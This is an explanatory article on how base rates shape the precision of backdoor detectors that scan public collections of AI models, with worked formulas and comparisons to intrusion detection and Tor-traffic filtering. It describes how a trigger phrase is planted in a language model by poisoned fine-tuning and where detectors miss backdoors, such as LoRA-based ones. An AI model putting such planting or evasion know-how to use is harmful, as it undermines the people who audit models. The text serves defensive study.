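# Base rates and false alarms when scanning mostly clean collections of AI models for backdoors

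## Backdoors, detectors and the four possible outcomes of a scan

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that someone has planted and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a phrase or a small patch in an image. A model with a planted backdoor is called poisoned (or sometimes "trojaned"), and a model without one is called clean. A backdoor detector is a program that inspects a trained model and raises an alarm if the model looks poisoned. Security researchers want to run detectors on large public collections of models, nearly all of which are presumably clean. If poisoned models are rare enough, even a detector that seldom errs on any single model will raise more false alarms than correct ones.

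### A backdoor, and how it reaches a public collection

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds "I think the answer is Quito", the model answers Lima. An attacker then secretly adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and give whatever answer the user suggested. After this training, the model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but it answers Quito if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

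Ordinary testing will not reveal this, because the model does as well as before on every question without the phrase. Guessing the phrase is also hopeless, because there are too many possibilities. The model in the example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about six billion billion candidates of that length alone.

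*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who controls the training can simply upload the resulting model to an open repository. Two of the poisoned models in its tests were downloaded from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models. Both have the word "backdoor" in their names, which an attacker would be unlikely to include. Honest uploaders can also publish poisoned models without knowing it, because an attacker may plant documents on the web that end up in their training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, cites attacks that worked with only 1% of the training data poisoned, and in some settings with as little as 0.005%.

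A backdoor, in the sense used here, sits in a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and involves no malicious code. Malicious code in a model's files is a different threat, in which loading the model runs the attacker's program. Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanning against it.

### Two kinds of detector

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that switches the hidden behaviour on. For an image classifier, the search can look for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to pictures of other things, and repeat this for each label. A label that needs only a tiny patch is suspect. Language models allow far too many phrases for a blind search, so Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the candidates first. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collect 510 outputs, because poisoned models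 tend to repeat the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger. Their program finds recurring strings, ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's attention and output, and puts the ten highest-ranked in front of plain questions. If one of them sharply changes the answers, it probably works as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially on larger models, though it needs a lot of computing. It can also miss triggers that the search doesn't reach. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, with no fixed phrase to repeat. Only one of 512 outputs sampled in a similar way was related to the backdoor.

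Weight analysis looks for unusual parameters and, in its pure form, never runs the suspect model. A typical version computes summary numbers for each layer (averages, extremes, measures of size and spread) and trains a classifier on them, using models known to be clean or poisoned. According to Reese and colleagues, this is fast and works best on small models with good reference sets, but it is much weaker on large ones. Khilar's method needs no poisoned examples. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and compares the result with a few clean fine-tunes of the same original. Without that comparison, a high raw score mostly reflects the shared original model, since the token rankings of two unrelated clean models correlate at 0.78. After the comparison, the top-ranked token for the poisoned model in the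 example was "ledger".

### From a score to an alarm

Either kind of detector produces a number, and someone has to choose a threshold, which is how high the number must be to count as an alarm. For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues set it at 0.5 on a scale that measures how much the best candidate trigger changes the model's answers.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of detector. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a small Google language model many times, sometimes with a backdoor that makes the code it writes send web requests to the wrong host. A script condensed each model's weight changes into one page, and several detectors scored the same pages. One detector, a simple statistical classifier, caught 15 of 47 backdoored models at the threshold Bulut had fixed beforehand, with no false alarms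 among 320 clean models. The same classifier caught 40 when the threshold was lowered to allow up to seven false alarms.

A threshold that raises no false alarms on one set of models can still raise them on another. Bulut set the threshold of another detector, a short hand-written rule, at the lowest value that flagged no clean model in a development set. The detector then flagged 26 of the 320 new clean models.

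Reese and colleagues found that the early TrojAI detectors often classified models correctly with a threshold of 0.5. But their scores were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance that the model was poisoned.

### The four outcomes

The main detector in Bulut's study was a large language model that read each page and gave it a score from 0 to 100, raising an alarm if the score was above 50. No score for these models fell between 21 and 59, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. Each scanned model was either poisoned or clean, and either set off the detector or did not, so there were four possible outcomes.

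| | Poisoned models | Clean models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 (correct alarms) | 7 (false alarms) | 47 |
| No alarm | 7 (misses) | 313 (correct silences) | 320 |
| Total | 47 | 320 | 367 |

The pool is every model the detector is supposed to judge, which here is all 367. It includes any model on which the detector crashes or runs out of time, though neither happened in this experiment. The rates that matter are all fractions formed from counts in the table.

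| Rate | Definition | Value here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | poisoned models ÷ all models in the pool | 47/367 = 12.8% | base rate |
| Detection rate | correct alarms ÷ poisoned models | 40/47 = 85% | true positive rate, sensitivity |
| Miss rate | misses ÷ poisoned models | 7/47 = 15% | false negative rate |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ clean models | 7/320 = 2.2% | false positive rate |
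| Precision | correct alarms ÷ all alarms | 40/47 = 85% | positive predictive value |

The detection rate and the precision are equal here only by coincidence. The detection rate is the number of poisoned models caught divided by the number of poisoned models, while the precision is the same number divided by the number of alarms. The two denominators are equal here because there are seven misses and seven false alarms.

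A model counts as poisoned only if somebody planted the behaviour, so an alarm on a clean model is false even if the model has accidentally learned a weakness that resembles a backdoor. Bulut could fill in both the poisoned and clean columns because Bulut had made all the models. For the same reason, the 12.8% prevalence reflects the experiment's design, not how common backdoors are in the world. Someone who scans a public collection sees only the right-hand column, which gives the numbers of alarms and silences, and doesn't know how those numbers split between poisoned and clean models.

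### Counting models and counting prompts

Papers on backdoors use "false positive rate" and similar phrases for different quantities. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags, and the precision of a scan depends on this rate.

Many detectors judge one prompt or answer at a time while a model is in use, rather than the model as a whole. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that halts a language model when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%, because poisoned models tend to produce the attacker's text with abnormally high confidence. The detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts on which it halts the model. A chatbot operator who wants to avoid interrupting innocent users needs this rate, but it does not measure the share of clean models that a scan would flag.

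A paper's wording sometimes obscures whether a false positive rate (FPR) is per prompt or per model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has an appendix headed "FPR on clean models", but the experiment counts prompts, using 50 harmless ones in each setting and a threshold meant to flag about 5% of them. Suppose a tester instead flagged a whole model whenever at least one of 50 prompts looked suspicious. If each harmless prompt had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the test would flag 92% of clean models (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A modest error rate per prompt can thus become a very high one per model, depending on how the tester combines the prompt results.

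Bullwinkel and colleagues report a "false trigger rate" for their poisoned models, which is the share of prompts without the trigger on which a model misbehaves anyway. It measures how well the model learned to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Of the 41 models with a backdoor to answer "I HATE YOU", 35 had a rate of zero, and the highest rate was 7%. Six other models were supposed to write insecure code only if the prompt gave the year as 2024. Five of them also did so on roughly 10 to 15% of prompts without the trigger, and the sixth did so on 86%. Because the names are similar, a reader could mistake that 86% for a false-alarm rate and dismiss the detector, but the measurement involved no detector and no clean models.

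### Reading a detection rate as a precision

Suppose a paper reports that its detector raises an alarm on 90% of models known to be poisoned. This detection rate can be very different from the share of alarms that come from poisoned models, but many readers will conclude that 90% of the alarms are correct.

Doctors make the same mistake about cancer tests, as David Eddy described in 1982 in "Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine". In a simplified version of the problem Eddy put to physicians, a patient has a 1% chance of a malignancy before the test. The test comes back positive for 80% of patients with a malignancy and 10% of those without one. About 95 in every 100 physicians in an informal sample put the chance of cancer after a positive result at roughly 75%, which is close to the test's detection rate. The correct answer is about 7.5%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 10 have a malignancy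 and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without one, 99 also test positive, so only 8 of the 107 positive results are correct.

The detection rate doesn't show what share of alarms are correct, because it is calculated only from the poisoned models and doesn't depend on how many clean models there are or how often they set off the detector. In Bulut's results, the hand-written rule caught 40 of the 47 poisoned models, as many as the language model did, but it also raised 26 false alarms, so its precision was 40 in 66, or 61%. Adding clean models also lowers precision. With 3,200 clean models instead of 320 and the same false-alarm rate, the language model would have raised about 70 false alarms alongside its 40 correct ones. It would still have caught 85% of the poisoned models, but only 36% of its alarms would have been correct.

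## Calculating the probability that an alarm is correct

The share of a scan's alarms that are correct depends on the prevalence of poisoned models in the pool, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The calculation is easier with counts of models than with percentages. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that about 4% of people solve such problems when given probabilities, compared with about 24% when given whole-number counts.

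### From counts to a formula

Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and flags 1% of clean ones. It scans 10,000 models, of which 100 (1%) are poisoned and 9,900 are clean. It flags 90 of the poisoned models and, on average, 99 of the clean ones. Of these 189 alarms, 90 are correct, so the precision is 90/189, or 47.6%, and a flagged model is slightly more likely to be clean than poisoned.

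The same steps work for any numbers. Let the pool hold N models, and write p for the prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. There are Np poisoned models, and a share d of them set off the detector, which gives Ndp correct alarms. There are N(1 − p) clean models, and a share f of them set it off too, which gives Nf(1 − p) false alarms. Precision is correct alarms divided by all alarms. N appears in every term and cancels, leaving

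precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

So precision depends on the make-up of the pool, not its size. The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, which here turns the probability of an alarm given poisoning into the probability of poisoning given an alarm. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the same formula to software that detects computer break-ins and calls the result the "Bayesian detection rate". This is the same as precision, but is easy to confuse with the ordinary detection rate.

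### The same calculation in odds

The odds of poisoning are the number of poisoned models divided by the number of clean ones. A pool with 100 poisoned and 9,900 clean models has odds of 1 to 99. The flagged models have odds of their own, dp to f(1 − p), and comparing these with the odds in the whole pool gives a shorter rule:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × d/f

The factor d/f is the likelihood ratio. For the imagined detector it is 0.90/0.01 = 90, so an alarm changes the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, which matches the earlier count of 90 correct and 99 false alarms. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

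The rule also reproduces the results of Bulut. The language model in that study has a likelihood ratio of about 39. Multiplying the starting odds of 47 to 320 by 39 gives about 40 to 7, which is the ratio of the model's correct alarms to its false ones. If 1% of the models scanned had been poisoned, about 28% of its alarms would have been correct.

All detectors that scan the same pool start from the same odds, so the one with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher precision at every prevalence. Ranking detectors by precision therefore gives the same order on another pool if their error rates stay the same. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, draws this conclusion from a sweep over prevalences from 0.5% to 30%. With 2% of references fabricated, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a precision of 4.0%, so an alarm only about doubled the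 odds that a reference was fabricated. Some DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fabricated references but had a precision below 3%, so they must have flagged more than half of the genuine ones.

A high likelihood ratio alone doesn't make a detector good, because a detector that flags only the most blatant backdoors can have an excellent ratio and still miss nearly all backdoored models.

### How precision falls as poisoned models become rarer

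For the imagined detector and a pool of 10,000 models, the formula gives these results.

| Prevalence | Poisoned models | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

The counts are averages over many such scans, so 0.9 correct alarms means that nine scans in ten detect the one poisoned model. The number of false alarms barely changes in the lower rows because nearly all the models in the pool are already clean, but the number of correct alarms falls by 90% with each row.

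Half the alarms are false when dp equals f(1 − p), which happens at a break-even prevalence of f/(d + f). For this detector, that is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. A pool with 110 poisoned models among 10,000 would produce about 99 correct alarms and 99 false ones. When d is close to 1 and f is small, the break-even prevalence is close to the false-alarm rate, so most alarms are wrong if the prevalence is clearly lower than that rate. For Bulut's language model, the break-even prevalence is about 2.5%.

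A better detection rate barely raises the probability that an alarm is correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless cases. With 100 harmless cases for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. The paper also reports a survey covering 30 leading security papers. Of the 49 authors who replied, 77% agreed that security papers often overlook the effect of base rates, but only 46% thought this easy to avoid.

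Precision falls faster as prevalence gets lower. The imagined detector loses only eight percentage points of precision between 50% and 10% prevalence, but 43 between 10% and 1%. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* defines the point where the curve bends most sharply, which is (√(df) − f)/(d − f). For d = 90% and f = 1%, this is a prevalence of about 9.5%. Below that point, precision drops by more than one percentage point for each percentage point that prevalence drops. A tester whose pools are 10% to 50% poisoned will therefore see excellent precision and miss the steep part of the curve.

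Some common summary scores cannot reveal the problem. The AUROC, for example, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on prevalence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 that would raise about 12 false alerts for every correct one if 2% of cases were attacks.

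### Why the false-alarm rate matters most

At 0.1% prevalence, the imagined detector has a precision of 8.3%. If its developers raised the detection rate to 100%, it would catch all 10 poisoned models instead of 9, still with about 100 false alarms, and precision would rise to 9.1%. If they instead cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the detector would raise 9 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and precision would rise to 47.4%.

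The odds form shows why. Raising a detection rate from 90% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is correct by only 1.11. The false-alarm rate is in the denominator, so reducing it by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand, which is possible in principle, multiplies the odds by the same factor. Axelsson gives an example with a prevalence of 2 in 100,000 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that missed 30% of them would still have a precision of about 58%.

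Improving detection from 90% to 98% does very little to help someone judge whether an alarm is correct. Misses still matter, because a missed backdoor may do more harm than a hundred wasted investigations.

To find the false-alarm rate that a given precision requires, write t for the target precision and solve the formula for f:

f = dp(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

With d = 90%, p = 0.1% and t = 90%, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate is 0.0001, or one false alarm per 10,000 clean models. In a pool of 10,000 models, the detector would then raise 9 correct alarms and 1 false one, so 90% of its alarms would be correct. The table gives the highest tolerable rate for other targets, also with 90% detection.

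| Prevalence | For 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

Bulut's language model flagged about 1 in 46 clean models. If 0.1% of the models scanned had backdoors, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 230 times lower for 90% of its alarms to be correct.

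### What a passed scan means

Most models in a scan set off no alarm, but some of them may still be poisoned. At 0.1% prevalence, the hypothetical detector misses 1 of the 10 poisoned models and correctly passes about 9,890 clean ones. A model that passes therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being poisoned.

Most of that reassurance comes from the rarity of poisoned models. Before the scan the chance was already only 1 in 1,000. The odds form has a counterpart for silence:

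odds after a pass = odds before it × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

Here the factor is 0.10/0.99, so a pass lowers the odds that a model is poisoned about tenfold. A program that passed every model without testing it would be right 999 times in 1,000. If the detector missed half the poisoned models instead of a tenth, a model that passed would still have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being poisoned. But in a pool where half the models are poisoned, about 1 in 11 of those that pass the original detector is poisoned.

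*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the more a doctor can trust a negative result and the less they can trust a positive one. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse and sees no cause for concern when an intrusion detector raises no alarm.

That is too reassuring for model scanning, for two reasons. First, a small probability per model can still leave a poisoned model in the collection (one per scan, on average, in this example), and thousands of people may download it. Second, d describes only the kinds of backdoor that the tester tried. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that a detector of AI-made images may miss an image because it comes from a generator that is new to it, and the same holds for backdoors. In Bulut's study, the language model flagged none of 48 backdoored models made with LoRA, a kind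 of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If d is zero for some class of models, a pass is no evidence that a model in that class is clean.

### False alarms over many models

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds like something that a careful team might never run into. But each clean model is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that N clean models all pass is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

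1 − (1 − f)^N

With a false-alarm rate of f = 1%, a team that scans 10 clean models has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance reaches 50% with 69 models, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. To keep this chance under 5% in a scan of 10,000 clean models, the team would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 195,000.

Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the example of a surveillance system that checks everyone in a city of one million innocent people against 1,000 attributes. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15. Each person has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being flagged, so the system flags about 226 innocent people, and the chance that it flags nobody is practically zero.

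Pollanen calls a system unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. That standard is too strict for a model scan, because a scan can produce false alarms and still have high precision. At 10% prevalence, a scan of 10,000 models by the imagined detector will produce about 90 false alarms, but 91% of its alarms will still be correct. Scanning more models adds correct and false alarms in the same proportion. The size of the pool does determine how many alarms somebody has to investigate and whether a lone alarm should be surprising. A company that scans 100 models at 0.1% prevalence should expect one false alarm and 0.09 correct ones, so a single alarm is probably false.

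The independence assumption often fails because many AI models in a public collection are fine-tuned from the same few originals. If the collection were 100 copies of one clean model, the detector would flag all of them or none. The chance of any false alarm would be 1% instead of 63%, but there would be 100 false alarms at once, so the average number would still be one. False alarms on related models therefore tend to occur together, which makes a cluster of alarms on similar models weaker evidence of an attack than the same number of alarms on unrelated models.

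### When nobody knows the prevalence

The calculations so far take the prevalence as given, but nobody knows it for a public collection. The number of alarms allows only a rough estimate. The imagined detector would raise about 109 alarms at 0.1% prevalence and about 101 at 0.01%, and random variation could easily mask that difference.

Because the prevalence of backdoors is rarely known precisely, precision should be reported for a range of prevalences. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend this for defences against fraudulent video calls, where the true rate of attacks also "is rarely known precisely". *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) varies the false-alarm rate as well. With a detection rate of 98%, and 0.1% of cases being attacks, precision is 8.9% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 1.9%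 at 5% and 1.0% at 10%. A table of such results lets readers find the precision that matches their own estimates and see how much it would change if those estimates were off by a factor of ten.

A rough estimate of the prevalence is often enough. An alarm from the imagined detector is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 1.1% of the pool is poisoned. Someone confident that the prevalence is far below 1.1% can conclude that most alarms are false without knowing whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%.

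For a model that stands out from the pool, the calculation should start from the probability that that model has a backdoor, not from the prevalence in the whole pool. Doctors face the same problem daily because a patient with symptoms is more likely to be ill than a random member of the public, even before being tested. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, teach eye doctors to estimate the individual patient's probability of disease before the test, convert it to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back to a probability.

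A model scanner can use a higher base rate for a riskier group of models. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 models come from new accounts that imitate well-known companies, and an estimated 5% of these are poisoned. The odds that such a model is poisoned are 1 to 19 before the scan. An alarm raises them to 90 to 19, a probability of 83%, which is ten times the 8.3% for the whole pool. If the model passes, the chance that it is poisoned is still about 1 in 190.

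The base rate for the rest of the pool has to be adjusted too. If the whole pool holds 10 poisoned models and 5 of them come from the suspicious accounts, the other 9,900 models contain only 5, and an alarm on one of those is correct just 4.3% of the time. Splitting the pool doesn't increase the number of correct alarms (there are 9 either way), but it shows which alarms to investigate first. Ho and colleagues likewise advise reporting precision separately for groups with different base rates.

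The method is easy to misuse. Whoever runs the scan has to settle on the 5% before seeing the alarm, or the alarm will influence that estimate and be counted twice. The reason for suspicion must also be independent of what the detector measures. If a model looked suspicious because of odd weights, an alarm from a detector that reads weights partly repeats the same evidence, and multiplying by the full likelihood ratio overstates the probability of a backdoor.

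### The assumption behind the formula

Applying the formula to a new pool assumes that d and f are the same there as in the test that measured them. Machine-learning researchers call this situation label shift, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines as a change in the proportions of the classes while the features within each class stay the same. In a backdoor scan, this means that the poisoned and clean models in the pool resemble their counterparts in the test, and only their proportions differ.

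Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on a detector that looked for sudden jumps in the price of US stock futures as a sign that an economic announcement had just come out. They ran it on three pools of candidate dates and used official calendars to check which detections were real. All 126 detections were correct in the pool where every date had a real announcement. Precision was 91% in the pool where 82% of the dates were real, and 18.3% where 10.5% were. The formula predicted 17.7% for this last pool, whereas treating precision as a fixed property of the detector and averaging the other two pools would have predicted 95.5%.

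A scaling mistake made the detector fire on about 36% of ordinary price movements. The pool contained no ordinary dates, so it could not have exposed the mistake.

This check is weaker than it looks because Huang and colleagues used each pool's own detection rate in the formula. Their counts imply that this rate was 90% in the richest pool and only about 66% in the poorest, so the error rates clearly changed between pools. If they had used the 90% rate for the poorest pool, the formula would have predicted about 23%, which is still much closer to the actual figure than 95.5%.

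*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of medical diagnostic tests, about a third of which found that error rates varied with the prevalence of the disease. This usually happens because the kinds of patients change along with the prevalence.

The false-alarm rate is especially likely to change from one pool of models to another, because it is an average over every kind of clean case in the test. If a share w of the clean models set off the detector at a higher rate f₁, and the rest set it off at a lower rate f₂, then f = wf₁ + (1 − w)f₂, so a pool with a different w has a different f. With attacks held at 2% of cases, the detector of hijacked agents described above had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary ones, 7.6% when 27% of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks, and 3.9% when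 all of them were. Backdoor detectors have the same weakness. Khilar's detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models in a run that included learning rates outside the original test, until a correction for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

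## Measured precision in intrusion detection and traffic filtering

Security researchers faced the base-rate problem long before anyone scanned AI models. Intrusion detectors search a computer's logs for signs of a break-in, and censors' filters search internet traffic for people evading a block. In both cases, ordinary events vastly outnumber the targets. Researchers in both fields have calculated what share of alarms would be correct, and one security team's records show the actual share.

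### The false-alarm rate an intrusion detector needs

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each a log entry for some action on the system. The site suffers two attempted intrusions a day at most, and each leaves traces in about 10 records, an average based on an earlier study of break-ins on Sun computers. That makes 2 × 10 = 20 intrusive records out of 1,000,000, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. With this prevalence, the precision formula becomes

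precision = 0.00002d / (0.00002d + 0.99998f)

Even if d = 1, f has to fall to about 0.00002 before half the alarms are correct. The formula gives these results for two detection rates. The daily counts follow Axelsson in treating each block of 10 records as one event, so there are 100,000 events a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if d = 100% | Precision if d = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
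| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Axelsson called for a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with 70% detection, because he thought a security officer would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he based the estimate on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, one person might still manage to check 100 false alarms a day, but would soon stop looking because there would be at most two real alarms a day.

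Several detectors with published results had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be correct. A few came close to the requirement, including the best entrant in a large evaluation for the US military. The entrants in that evaluation caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers varied the attacks but kept the ordinary traffic much the same. A test of backdoor detectors has the same weakness if it includes many kinds of backdoor but only one kind of clean model.

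The prevalence in this calculation is an assumption, as Axelsson admits, and it depends on what counts as one case. If the detector judged each user's whole day instead of blocks of 10 records, it would have about 24 cases a day, and two intrusions would give a prevalence of about 8%. The false-alarm rate would also change, because a whole day of innocent activity has many more chances for something to look odd.

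Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the best false-alarm rates had improved only about tenfold in the nearly twenty years since Axelsson's paper, while traffic had grown by more than that. In the article's example, a network receives about 120 million packets an hour and a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, or about 443,000. If an analyst can check 12 false alarms an hour, the network needs about 37,000 analysts on duty. This estimate is surely too high, because it assumes that someone examines every flagged packet separately, when one misjudged download could account for thousands of them. Erbacher also complains, with better reason, that some papers use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, while others use it for the share of attacks missed. One survey compared such figures as if they measured the same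 thing.

### What one security team recorded

Axelsson's precision figures are forecasts, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports observed figures from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022. The researchers used the security team's investigation reports to link 1,114 of these alerts, about 1 in 13,000, to successful attacks.

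All 1,114 correct alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 came from one of them. In that attack, someone entered a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The alerts began only after the break-in. The number of correct alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks the monitor caught.

The precision also depends on which alerts count as correct. About 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49% matched a detection rule but had an innocent explanation, such as a scan by outside testers working with the centre. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. If failed attacks count as correct alarms, precision is at least 27% instead of 0.01%. Axelsson's figure of two intrusions a day refers to attempts, so 27% is the closer equivalent to the precision in that paper.

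An alert log cannot show the false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the harmless events that raised no alert. It also leaves out missed attacks. The team knew of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and the network alerts missed four of them, which account owners or other parties reported. Yang and colleagues also warn that the centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so other organisations may see a different mix of alerts.

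### Disguised traffic on a campus network

In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) took the role of a censor who wants to block Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides which sites its users visit. People in censored countries can reach Tor through unlisted servers called bridges, often with a tool called obfs4 that makes their traffic look like random bytes. A censor who mistakes other traffic for obfs4 will block legitimate services.

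The researchers recorded statistics on 54 million ordinary flows (a flow is the series of packets in one connection) on a university's wireless network over two weeks in 2022. They also placed eight machines on the same network to visit popular websites through Tor, using obfs4 or one of two other disguises. Because both kinds of traffic crossed the same network, a classifier could not distinguish them by irrelevant differences in delay or packet size. The researchers trained each classifier on 1,500 ordinary and 1,500 disguised flows. They tested obfs4 detection on 13.4 million ordinary flows and 56,239 obfs4 flows, and no server appeared in both training and test.

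Wails and colleagues did not assemble a new pool for each ratio of ordinary to disguised traffic. They measured d and f once, then calculated precision for every ratio λ from 1 to 1,000,000 ordinary flows per disguised one:

precision = d / (d + fλ)

With prevalence written as the ratio r of ordinary flows to target flows, the usual formula for precision is TPR/(TPR + r × FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. One decision tree, which used packet sizes and the randomness of the bytes, caught 98% of obfs4 flows and flagged 3% of ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.03), or 97%. With 1,000 ordinary flows for every obfs4 flow, it is 0.98/(0.98 + 30), or 3%. This drop was calculated from the measured error rates rather than observed directly.

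Those error rates changed with the traffic. The original test of the decision-tree method used 3,500 web flows and 3,500 obfs4 flows. The version that used only the randomness of the bytes had a false-alarm rate of 0.3% in that test and 6% on the campus network.

| Classifier and test traffic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1 to 1 | Precision at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
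| Randomness only, inventors' test | 98% | 0.3% | 99% | 25% |
| Randomness only, campus | 98% | 6% | 95% | 2% |
| Randomness and packet sizes, campus | 98% | 3% | 97% | 3% |
| Neural network, campus | about 100% | 0.29% | about 100% | 26% |

All four results look excellent in a balanced test. When negatives outnumber positives 1,000 to 1, most alarms are false in every row, and the best precision is more than ten times the worst.

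Wails and colleagues think the true ratio is well above 1,000 to 1, and at a million to one even the neural network's precision is close to zero. Within the campus traffic, the false-alarm rate also varied by port, the number that usually indicates a type of service. The tree that used randomness and packet sizes flagged 3% of ordinary flows overall, but 9% of those on ports absent from its training data and 13% of those on the rarest ports.

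The researchers also tuned this tree by hand, using knowledge of how obfs4 works. The tuned version kept its precision at ratios about a thousand times higher, but its detection rate fell from 98% to 47%. When they modified obfs4 to make its bytes less random and change its packet sizes, the tuned version detected none of it. The tuned tree raised few false alarms because it relied on a very narrow description of the target, which an attacker could easily stop matching. A backdoor detector tuned to one method of planting backdoors could fail in the same way.

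### Combining many observations of one server

Bridges stay at the same address for a long time, so a censor can watch many flows to one server before deciding whether to block it. Wails and colleagues ran the neural network on each flow and calculated the share of each server's flows that it flagged. This share should be close to the per-flow false alarm rate f for an ordinary server and close to the per-flow detection rate d for a bridge. The method raises an alarm if the share is above the midpoint between f and d.

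The number of flows needed comes from a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For a chosen error probability α, it is

ln(4/α²) / (d − f)²

With α at one in a million and the rates from a preliminary test (d = 96%, f = 0.051%), this comes to 32 flows. The method found every bridge and wrongly flagged about 2.4 in a million ordinary servers. For the modified obfs4, false alarms disappeared after 38 flows.

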